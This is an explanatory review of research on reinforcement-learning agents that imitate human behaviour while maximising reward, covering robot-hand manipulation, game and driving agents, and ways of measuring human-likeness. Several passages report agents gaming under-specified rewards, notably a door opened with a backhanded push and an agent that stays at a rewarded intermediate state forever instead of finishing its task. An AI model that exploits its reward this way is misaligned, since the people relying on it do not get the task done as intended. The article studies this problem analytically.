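# Human-like reinforcement-learning agents: imitating people while maximising reward

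## Reward, demonstrations and imitation: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Human-like reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do the task roughly as people do it. Game designers want this for characters that feel like other players, and roboticists want it for machines that work next to people. The two goals can conflict because a score seldom captures everything about how a person would act.

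### A hand and a door

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several agents to use a simulated robot hand to undo a door's latch and swing the door open until the door touches a stopper. One agent, which used the RLPD algorithm, opened the door in nearly every attempt. It pressed the handle down with the back of its hand while pulling, without properly holding the handle. One person who watched the video wrote, "Its wrist performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely."

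A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door* page documents a version of this task in which the state is 39 numbers: the angles of the arm and finger joints, the positions of the palm and the handle, the angles of the latch and the door hinge, and a flag that turns to 1 once the door is open. An *action* here is 28 numbers between −1 and 1 that set target positions for the joints of the hand and arm. A *policy* is the agent's rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which here lasts 200 steps, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

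The environment returns a *reward* after every action. The door task has two reward schemes. The sparse one gives 10 when the door is open and −0.1 otherwise. The dense one subtracts a tenth of the distance between palm and handle, a tenth of the squared gap between the hinge's angle and the fully open position, and a penalty for joint speed with a multiplier of 0.00001. It also adds bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 as the hinge passes 0.2, 1.0 and 1.35 radians. Neither scheme includes a term for whether the fingers close around the handle.

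What the agent maximises is the *return*, the total reward over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 10 adds about 6.1 to the return at step 50 but about 3.7 at step 100. Discounting therefore favours an agent that opens the door sooner, even if a person would not hurry.

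### The Adroit tasks and their demonstrations

The door task is one of four that researchers in this field often use, largely because they come with recorded demonstrations. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, built the tasks around a simulated copy of Adroit, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 independently moving joints. The door task has 28 because the arm adds four. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, packaged the tasks and recordings into a public benchmark, with 25 trajectories per task in the sets labelled "human".

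| Task | What the hand must do | Success | Recorded steps in the 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Undo a stiff latch and open the door | The door touches the stopper | 6,729 |
| Hammer | Pick up a hammer and drive in a nail | The whole nail is inside the board | 11,310 |
| Pen | Turn a pen in the hand to match a target | The orientations match within a tolerance | 5,000 |
| Relocate | Pick up a ball and carry it to a target | The ball is close enough to the target | 9,942 |

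Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. A headset showed the person the scene in depth, a sensor glove captured their finger movements, and a tracker followed the base of their hand. The simulated hand moved accordingly. Controlling a robot's body from a distance in this way is called teleoperation. They also added random noise of up to 0.1 radians per joint at each step, so that the recordings would cover positions slightly off the demonstrator's path.

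The pen recordings come from a trained reinforcement-learning agent, not from people. The pen task was hard to demonstrate in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so Rajeswaran and colleagues trained an agent for many iterations on a carefully designed reward and used it as the demonstrator. The benchmark nonetheless labels its trajectories "human". An agent that closely matches the pen data therefore resembles another trained agent, and any claim about human-likeness on that task needs this qualification.

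An agent that copied the human demonstrators' speed as well as their movements would also often run out of time. The 25 demonstrations for each task average 269 steps for door and 452 for hammer, yet a door episode ends after 200. *MoDem* (2022), a method for learning from camera images with only five demonstrations, used an easier success test for these two tasks because fewer than five of the human demonstrations passed the strict test within its limits of 200 steps for door and 250 for hammer.

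### Learning by copying

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. *Behavioural cloning* treats every recorded moment as an exercise with a known answer: the state is the question and the demonstrator's action is the answer. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

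where $D$ is the set of recorded state–action pairs and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. A policy that gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11 for that moment; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. For joint angles, which vary continuously, the policy typically puts out a bell curve around a predicted action, and if the width of the curve is fixed, the loss comes down to the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded angles. Reward appears nowhere in it.

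The loss is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which recurs throughout this field and measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is the average, over actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, with each action weighted by its probability under the distribution named first. If a person at the door grasps the handle with probability 0.9 and pushes it with probability 0.1, while an agent does each half the time, the divergence is 0.37 with the person named first and 0.51 with the agent named first.

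With unlimited recordings, minimising the cloning loss is equivalent to minimising KL(demonstrator ‖ clone). Some later methods keep the clone fixed as an anchor policy and penalise a reward-maximising agent for deviating from it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues report that policies trained by cloning alone were usually unsuccessful on the Adroit tasks. The hammer clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The small number of demonstrations, 25, only partly explains these failures.

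### Why small errors grow

Cloning trains the policy on states the demonstrator visited, then runs it on states the policy reaches itself. If the clone moves the hand a centimetre too far to the left, the hand is in a position that no demonstrator's hand was ever quite in. The policy has less relevant training data there, so its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the hand moves even further from the demonstrated positions.

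Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Let every step carry a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\epsilon$$

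The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of steps that mistake can affect, both of which grow with the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the argument in its simplest form. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a clone that never recovers loses the reward for all $T-t+1$ steps from step $t$ onward.

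A clone that errs once in a thousand steps on familiar ground would make an average of 0.2 mistakes in a 200-step task if no error affected what followed. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses about 19 steps on average, and the upper bound is 40. Doubling the task to 400 steps only doubles the average number of harmless mistakes, to 0.4, but the expected loss for the clone that cannot recover rises to about 70 steps, nearly four times as many, and the bound rises to 160.

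Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the imitator's shortfall does grow with the square of the task's length, as the limit allows. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) contains a proof of a similar result in terms of KL divergence, in which the shortfall in return can grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the task's length, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps.

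Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The clone acts, the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each state the clone reached, and the clone is trained again with these answers added to the data. If the demonstrator could recover from the clone's mistakes within a few steps, the gap between the clone's performance and the demonstrator's grows only in proportion to the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that when mistakes are irreparable, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case without further assumptions, even if it can consult the demonstrator as it learns. DAgger's questions can also be difficult to answer. A demonstrator can feasibly say how they would steer a car from the clone's position on the road, but would find it much harder to name 28 joint targets for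 a hand that is already in an odd posture.

Later theoretical work has revised this picture in both directions. For tasks with a limited set of actions, the literature review in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that plain cloning's error grows at most quadratically with task length, and cites a 2024 result in which a different loss removes the penalty for length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) casts some doubt on the experimental case for DAgger-style methods, because the comparisons that favour them typically do not isolate the effect of the loss.

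The problem is worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and would settle down by itself. The instability comes from the loop between the system and an imperfect imitator. This result is relevant to the Adroit robot hand because each of its actions is a list of continuous joint targets. One remedy is to use demonstrations that cover more of the surrounding states, which is roughly why noise was added to the Adroit recordings. Another is to use policies that commit to several actions at a time.

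### Demonstrations as help, demonstrations as a standard

A clone also gets no signal of how well the task is going, so it has no means of improving on its demonstrator. Reinforcement learning can keep improving once it finds some reward, but random movements of a many-jointed hand almost never open a door. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that, with the sparse reward, reinforcement learning alone never succeeded on the door, hammer or relocate tasks, however long it ran.

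So researchers began to use demonstrations to help agents earn reward. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the return that will follow each available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. In 2017 Todd Hester and colleagues trained this network on recorded demonstrations before the agent began to practise. RLPD, published in 2023, combined recorded data with the agent's new experience. In such methods the recordings help the agent find reward. The goal is still a high return, so if the agent finds a quicker route that no demonstrator took, training favours that route.

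Demonstrations can also serve as a standard, in which case the finished agent should resemble the people in the recordings. An agent that opens the door in some other way falls short, even if it opens the door every time. Guo and colleagues adopt this standard when they ask for agents that succeed and also behave like humans. Their RLPD agent, with its backhanded push, shows that an algorithm can use demonstrations for help and still fall far short of the standard. The example is slightly imperfect because Guo and colleagues describe RLPD as learning with the aid of human demonstrations, but do not name it among the agents they trained on the demonstration set.

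In other experiments, demonstrations added to help learning did make the resulting behaviour more human-like. Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained a policy to copy the demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra term in each update that pulled the policy towards the recorded actions. Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), cut the practice needed for the door from about 16 hours of simulated robot time to under 5, and for relocating the ball from 98 hours to under 6. The resulting movements also looked natural, whereas the hand trained only on reward gripped the hammer strangely and used its wrist oddly on the latch. The researchers judged this from video and conceded that the quality of a movement is hard to quantify.

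Other groups saw the same effect with the same method. In *From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022), a different robot hand, trained on reward alone, opened a door by pressing hard on the handle and relying purely on friction. When demonstrations were added, it grasped the handle. In the cup-pouring task of *Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations* (2022), the agent given demonstrations was more likely to stick with the behaviour they showed.

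DAPG's pull towards the recordings is designed to fade during training. Its coefficient shrinks by 5% per iteration, so only about 12% of it was left by the 42nd iteration, when the door policy reached 90% success. The human style probably survived because the policy started close to human movement and reinforcement learning improved it in small steps, reaching a good solution before the movement had changed much. That is a fortunate by-product of where training began and how soon it stopped. A longer run, or a reward that gave more weight to speed, could erode the resemblance, and the return would not reflect the loss.

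### From the imitation game to game characters

The wish for machines that pass as people is older than reinforcement learning. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Researchers later used video games to test whether a machine could pass as a person by how it moves rather than how it converses.

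*Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play* (Zambetta, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, held from 2009 to 2012, in which teams entered programs to complete as many levels as possible of a Mario clone. The clear winner was A*, a classic search algorithm that looks ahead for the shortest path. Because the game is deterministic, A* could predict the result of every jump exactly. It completed harder and harder levels with timing that no person could manage, and its play looked completely unnatural to people. The organisers responded by adding a separate track for programs that played like humans. Most entrants in that track used hand-written rules, supervised learning or evolutionary methods, and the most convincing was a neural network tuned by simulated evolution.

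Zambetta and colleagues recorded three experienced Mario players and chose the one with the highest average score as the expert. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The program's input was a five-by-five grid of cells around Mario, along with features such as the direction of the nearest enemy or coin. It searched for weights on those features that would lead a reward-maximising player to encounter them about as often as the expert did, and after ten rounds the match was nearly exact. The levels were simple, with no gaps to jump and only two kinds of enemy. Matching the expert's averages does not guarantee that a spectator will take the program for a person, so the researchers tested this with an online questionnaire that showed a clip of the expert next to one of the program. Guo and colleagues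 used much the same test for a robot hand in 2025.

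## Why maximising reward yields behaviour people would not show

The A* program that won the Mario contests outscored its rivals and played like no person. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often diverge from people in a similar way, and the usual explanations fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. A reward specifies an outcome, and many different behaviours bring that outcome about.
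2. Discounting and time limits make faster behaviour worth more, while people are usually content to finish in good time.
3. An agent has no fatigue, no reaction delay and no body to injure, so movements that people avoid cost it nothing.
4. When other actors are present, agents that practise with copies of themselves settle on conventions that people do not share.

If the premises hold, the behaviour with the highest return will seldom be the behaviour of a person.

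### A nail, 451 steps and a limit of 200

In the Adroit hammer task, a simulated hand drives in a nail. Guo and colleagues calculated that the human demonstrators took 451.4 steps on average. They say the environment ends every attempt after 200 steps and counts it as a failure if the nail is not yet in. A person working at the average demonstrated pace would therefore fail, and an agent must be more than twice as fast to succeed. RLPD, the algorithm behind the backhanded door-opener, succeeded in every attempt.

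Guo and colleagues also collected remarks from people who watched clips of the task, and these suggest how a person uses the extra steps. One viewer approved of an agent that took hold of the hammer, struck lightly to aim, then struck harder. Another doubted that a person would drive the nail in with a single blow. The success test depends only on whether the whole nail is inside the board, so a careful first tap earns no reward in itself and takes time.

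Part of the mismatch arises because the demonstrators worked in virtual reality, and someone holding a real hammer would probably be quicker. The figure of 451 steps therefore describes how people do the task with this equipment. The demonstrations are still the only human standard that the benchmark provides, and the time limit excludes nearly all of them. When Guo and colleagues lengthened the episodes, an agent built from human movements succeeded more often.

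### Many behaviours earn the same return

The sparse reward in the door task depends only on whether the door is open. More generally, suppose that the reward at each step depends on some limited feature $\phi(s_t)$ of the state, such as the angle of a hinge or the depth of a nail. Then for any two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$,

$$\phi(s_t) = \phi(s'_t) \ \text{for every } t \quad \Rightarrow \quad G(\tau) = G(\tau')$$

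Two hands that open the door at the same step earn the same return, however their fingers move. Maximising the return can narrow the options to a set of equally good trajectories, but it does not determine which one the agent learns. That depends on chance factors such as the agent's random starting parameters and the first successful movement it finds.

The agent that pressed the handle with the back of its hand opened the door in 96% of attempts. A proper grip could hardly have improved on that, so changing would have earned the agent almost no extra reward. SAC, an algorithm that Guo and colleagues trained without demonstrations, opened the door in 43% of attempts. Viewers who saw its clips next to human ones almost never mistook it for the person.

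Driving raises the same problem. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave agents a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They point out that an agent with only this goal may well learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Their simulator limits sideways movement and acceleration, which rules out some physically impossible manoeuvres, but it doesn't favour any driving style.

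Designers often add further terms to a reward, which break ties, but not necessarily in favour of human-like behaviour. In the dense door reward, the term for the distance between palm and handle subtracts only 0.005 per step if the hand stays five centimetres away, whereas the bonus for an open door is 10.

A better objection is that the human way may be the efficient way. People have had long practice at opening doors, and a firm grip is less likely to slip. An agent that maximises its expected return should abandon the alternatives if they are unreliable. This probably explains why some agents find natural-looking solutions, but an agent has little reason to abandon an odd solution that works 96% of the time.

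### Why the agent hurries

Discounting favours an early finish. In the driving study, Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. Their agent took 38 steps on average to finish a trip when they trained it on reward alone, and 64 when they also penalised it for departing from a model of human driving. The table gives the discounted value of a single reward of 1 at those two times and at the two times from the hammer task.

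| When the reward arrives | Step | Value at 0.99 | Value at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving agent trained on reward alone | 38 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Driving agent also held near human driving | 64 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Time limit in the hammer task | 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Average hammer demonstration | 451 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the faster trip is worth about 30% more than the slower one. As a rough calculation, suppose that the slower trip never ends in a collision, and that a collision on the faster trip comes at step 38, gives a reward of −1 and prevents the agent from earning the reward for arriving. The faster trip then has the higher expected return as long as fewer than about 11% of such trips end in a collision. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the agent would be accepting that risk to save 2.6 seconds.

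People do not usually drive like this. Cornelisse and colleagues say that a driver wants to arrive on time, not as quickly as possible. They call this *satisficing*, which means accepting any result that is good enough, and contrast it with optimising.

A time limit has a similar but more abrupt effect. In the hammer task, an agent gets full credit for succeeding at step 199 but none at step 201. An agent that works at a human pace may also never receive the reward it needs to learn that it is on the right track.

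Acting faster can raise the return even without discounting. The sparse door reward accrues at every step while the door is open, so over 200 steps a hand that opens it at step 50 receives 1,495, and one that opens it at step 150 receives 485. In Guo and colleagues' results, RLPD received much more reward than an agent restricted to human-derived movements because it opened the door sooner, even though the two opened it about equally often.

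The discount factor may be only a technical convenience, chosen to make learning stable, and researchers could weaken the pressure to rush by setting it closer to 1. At 0.999, the advantage of the faster trip falls from 30% to under 3%, which might be too small for a noisy training process to pick up, but a perfect maximiser would still take the faster trip. If the discount factor is exactly 1 and the only reward comes on arrival, every arrival before the time limit earns the same amount, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to rush or to keep a human pace.

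The premise is also weaker when people are in a hurry. A speedrunner, who tries to finish a video game in record time, has nearly the same objective as an agent that discounts future reward. Any remaining difference in their play would have to come from something other than how they value time.

### Movements that cost the agent nothing

A person who swings a hammer as hard as possible risks a sore wrist and tires after a few blows. The simulated hand doesn't get sore or tired, so violent movement carries no penalty unless a designer adds one. The dense door reward does penalise joint speed, but only very slightly.

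Computer games provide clearer cases. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on Banana Collector, a 3D game about gathering bananas. It scored well, but it often shook or spun in a way that human players found unsettling. A person who played this way would soon get tired and probably dizzy. The researchers also noticed the same shaking in a demonstration video of For The Win, an agent that plays the shooting game Quake III Arena.

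Without a reaction delay, an agent can act faster than people can. Ho and colleagues report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes peaked at 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute when its rate of play had no limit. They put the human maximum at 600. AlphaStar's developers capped the rate to make comparisons with human players fair.

Ho and colleagues drew on work by Nobuto Fujii and colleagues, who in 2013 described the "biological constraints" on human play, including errors of perception, delays in perceiving and moving, and physical fatigue. Fujii and colleagues proposed building such limits into a Mario agent. They would add random noise to the game state to imitate faulty perception, and delay each frame before it reached the agent to imitate slow reactions.

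Designers can add these limits, and the cap on AlphaStar shows that a limit can work, so the missing body is arguably a feature of the set-up rather than of reward maximisation itself. But each limit deals with only one known difference. A cap on actions per minute doesn't limit how precisely the agent times each action, and designers have to notice a difference and decide that it matters before they can add a limit for it.

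Some of the odd movement is useful. Ho and colleagues found that an agent needs a minimum amount of shaking to collect bananas effectively, and they note that human players sometimes shake and spin too. They therefore penalised these movements rather than banning them, with the penalty taking effect as the agent's score approaches an acceptable level.

### Conventions that people do not share

The hammer and door tasks involve a single actor. When a task involves several, the best action for each depends on what the others will do. In *self-play*, researchers train an agent against or alongside copies of itself, so it learns to expect others to behave as it does.

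This matters less in competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent plans for a perfect partner and expects 8, but when the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

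To test the idea, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The experiment used five kitchen layouts, including one where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither can deliver a soup alone.

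Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout. They split these in half and trained a behavioural clone on each half. A reinforcement-learning agent practised with one clone, and the other stood in for a human partner in the tests. They compared the agent with one trained by self-play and one trained in a small population of agents that practised with each other.

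The agents that had never trained with a human model did very well with agents like themselves and much worse with the stand-in for a human. They struggled even to match a plain clone in the same role. The agent that had trained with a clone did clearly better.

Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with real people. They recruited 60 participants online and paired each with one type of agent for 400-step games in all five layouts. The agent that had practised with a clone scored higher than the others in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

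That result depends partly on which games the researchers counted. They excluded 41 games in which participants were not cooperating, often getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). People also adapted to the agents during a game, which may have hidden some of the difference.

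The failures came from habits that made sense only when an agent played with copies of itself. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait for the human to deliver a soup from there while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two kept colliding until the human gave way.

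A low joint score alone does not show that an agent behaves unlike a person, since two people can also get in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues compared the agents with people more directly by using each agent to predict participants' actions. The self-play and population-trained agents did poorly, while the clones did reasonably well.

An alternative explanation is that practising with a clone helps because the clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so exposes the learner to more situations. Its resemblance to people may not matter. The paper raises this possibility but considers it unlikely, partly because population training should also have made agents more robust and did not help. It allows, however, that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

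Later work suggests that this possibility deserved more weight. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several deliberately different conventions and tested it with people in the ring-shaped kitchen. This agent was the only one in the study to score higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Ordinary self-play had found a convention that worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) extends the approach to varied kitchens as well as varied partners. In a study with 73 participants, its method played better with unfamiliar people than earlier methods did.

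Practising with varied partners can therefore provide much of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues got from a human model, but it falls short if all the partners are good at earning reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates this with a kitchen that stocks both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner that maximises reward makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may cook with tomatoes anyway, and an agent that has practised only with onion cooks then spoils the person's soup. To prepare an agent for such people, designers must include practice partners that do not maximise reward.

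### Is the reward to blame?

All this evidence might show only that the rewards were badly written. On this view, an agent with a good enough reward and enough practice would behave like a person without ever seeing one.

The best support for this view comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained agents over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. The training used no recordings of human drivers. The agents still learned to take turns where lanes merge, to get through crowded roundabouts and to turn round when an accident blocked the road. A single policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of them based on recorded real-world traffic.

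The policy also scored 0.62 on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated drivers match recorded human ones, ahead of several models trained on human recordings. In long simulated runs it travelled more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the comparison favours the policy because every other road user in those runs was a copy of it set to prioritise safety.

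The result shows that an agent can drive in a recognisably human way without human data. The agent still had human guidance, because its designers built some of their knowledge of human driving into the reward. The reward included terms for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, and penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs, and accelerating or jerking too sharply. These terms largely reflect traffic rules and the limits of human comfort.

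The training method supports this reading. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each simulated driver its own randomly chosen weights on the reward terms. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a rare few were willing to drive against the traffic. All of them used the same neural network and maximised reward, but their driving styles varied with their weights.

Researchers disagree about how much design work this took. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic" and say they avoided delicate terms. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and several kinds of randomisation, and describe such work as laborious and brittle. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers. Nine terms are many more than the goal and the collision penalty that define success, though they may well be few for a task as complicated as driving.

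The score of 0.62 is also hard to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues report 0.680 on the same benchmark for their agent trained on reward alone, which rushed through its trips. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because their agent had practised on scenes from the same collection of recordings, but an agent can evidently score in this range while driving in a way that few people would.

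Others who work on self-play driving still treat the gap as a problem. *SPACeR* (2025) acknowledges that Gigaflow produced robust driving, but lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the Gigaflow results with different software. The new agents performed worse than the originals, and the researchers examined where the agents' driving differed from people's.

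Driving is also an unusually favourable case, because people have already written down many of its conventions, whereas no comparable code exists for hammering a nail. Trying to get human-like behaviour by rewarding the steps people go through when hammering, such as a firm grip and a light first tap, can go badly wrong.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent starts in a waiting state, where it receives no reward. To reach its goal, it must pass through an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 and can stay indefinitely. It receives a large reward at the goal and then returns to the waiting state.

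Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the waiting state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a designer notices that people always pass through the intermediate state, and changes its reward from −1 to 1. A full round now earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the original reward, it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

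Marklund and colleagues conclude that rewarding the means does not reliably lead an agent to do a task as a person would. The danger depends on the task. In their example, the agent can rarely return to the goal but can stay at the means. In the door task, the agent receives a reward of 10 at every step while the door is open, so a small bonus for gripping the handle would probably do no harm. A task in which the hand hammers in one nail after another, with a long wait between them, would be closer to their example.

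The four premises therefore give good reason to expect divergence, but they do not make it inevitable. A person's way of doing a task can be the highest-scoring way, and in chess, researchers have found cases in which playing strength and human-likeness rise together. In the hammer task with its usual time limit, by contrast, the average human performance counts as a failure, so an agent has to move away from it as it gets better at earning the reward.

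## What it means for behaviour to be human-like

Researchers use at least four definitions of human-like behaviour, which differ in how far an agent can depart from human demonstrations and still count as human-like. In the table, $\tau$ is a trajectory, $P_H(\tau)$ is how likely a specified group of people is to produce it on the task, and $P_A(\tau)$ is how likely the agent is to produce it.

| Definition | An agent is human-like if |
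|---|---|
| Membership | its trajectories lie in a set $\mathcal{H}$ of human trajectories |
| Distribution | $P_A(\tau) = P_H(\tau)$ for every $\tau$ |
| Indistinguishability | a judge shown a human clip and an agent clip picks the human one only half the time |
| Negative definition | its trajectories avoid a set $\mathcal{N}$ of things that no person would do |

The distribution definition is the strictest. An agent that met it exactly would do only what people might do, and no judge could distinguish it from a person better than chance. The other three definitions are easier to meet, and each gives the wrong answer in different cases.

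### Membership in a set of human trajectories

Guo and colleagues take a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded human action sequences and define a "human manifold":

$$\mathcal{H} = \{\tau \mid \tau \in \mathcal{D}\}$$

The agent must then choose the sequence in $\mathcal{H}$ that earns the most reward. Taken literally, $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the recordings, so even the tenth of the demonstrations that Guo and colleagues set aside for testing would not count as human. The literal set is also hard to use, because the agent's current state rarely matches the start of a stored segment exactly.

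Researchers therefore have to widen the set of trajectories that count as human-like. They could admit any trajectory within a fixed distance of a recording, but a small distance would exclude much of what people do, and a large one might include the backhanded push on the door handle. Guo and colleagues instead train a neural network to compress short human action sequences into a small number of codes, and to turn a code and the current state back into actions. The network can produce actions in states that no demonstrator reached, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a person would act that way there.

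A trajectory can also be odd as a whole even if each segment is human-like. For example, a hand that repeatedly grips and releases a handle until time runs out might be moving in a human-like way in every segment.

Filling the gaps between recordings by averaging is particularly risky. Suppose half of people pass a pillar one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right. The average path runs into the pillar. A policy that minimises squared distance from the recordings will take that path, because its expected squared error is 1. Always passing on the right is a human choice, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2.

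This problem is known as mode averaging. Lin's (2025) doctoral dissertation on styles of play in video games, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related point that human-like behaviour is not a convex set, meaning that a blend of two human-like behaviours may not itself be human-like. One remedy is a policy that can represent several separate options. Lin discusses diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into an action and so can produce either the left route or the right one. Guo and colleagues' codes can also represent both routes if each route gets a different code.

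### Doing things as often as people do

An agent that always passes the pillar on the right stays within the set of human behaviours, but it doesn't meet the distribution definition because half of people go left. That may not matter for a single game character, but a simulated crowd in which everyone went right would look wrong.

Common measures can miss this kind of failure. Researchers who model human chess usually report *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that this measure ignores how much human decisions naturally vary. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% choose another, a program that always plays the first move agrees with a randomly chosen player 60% of the time. A program that plays each move as often as people do agrees only 52% of the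 time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though it reproduces the human distribution exactly.

People's behaviour also varies with circumstances, so an agent can match them on average and still be wrong in nearly every situation. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical models on online games and gave only one of them the players' clocks. They measured how much worse each move was than a chess engine's best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). People lost 60 centipawns on average when they had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%. The model without the clock played too weakly when there was plenty of time, and about 15 centipawns too strongly in the most rushed positions.

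In those rushed positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time. The model with the clock blundered 11.4% of the time and the model without it 9.5%. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the model with the clock the same positions with a false clock that showed plenty of time, and its rate fell to 9.0%. The difference therefore comes from the clock rather than from the kind of position that arises late in a game. The models' blunder rates come from a single training run each.

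This is a fairly clear example of an agent that fails in a human way. Under the distribution definition, its blunders make it more human-like if it makes them as often as people do and in the same places.

In the hammer task, one of Guo and colleagues' agents never drove in the nail, yet it scored 0.92 for the similarity of its actions to human ones, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is as close as the demonstrations are to each other. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, built a similar agent that scored 0.94 and succeeded in 87% of attempts. Most of the demonstrators would have run out of time too, so the first agent's failure might resemble theirs, but the score alone does not show whether an agent worked carefully and ran out of time or merely moved the hammer in a human-like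 way.

### Convincing a judge

Luqman and colleagues asked 22 people to judge clips of the Adroit tasks. One judge watched a recording of a real person carrying a ball to its target, in which the hand overshot and corrected itself twice before settling, and decided that it was not human. When judges compared human clips with clips of agents built from human movements, they picked the human clip as more human-like only 71% of the time.

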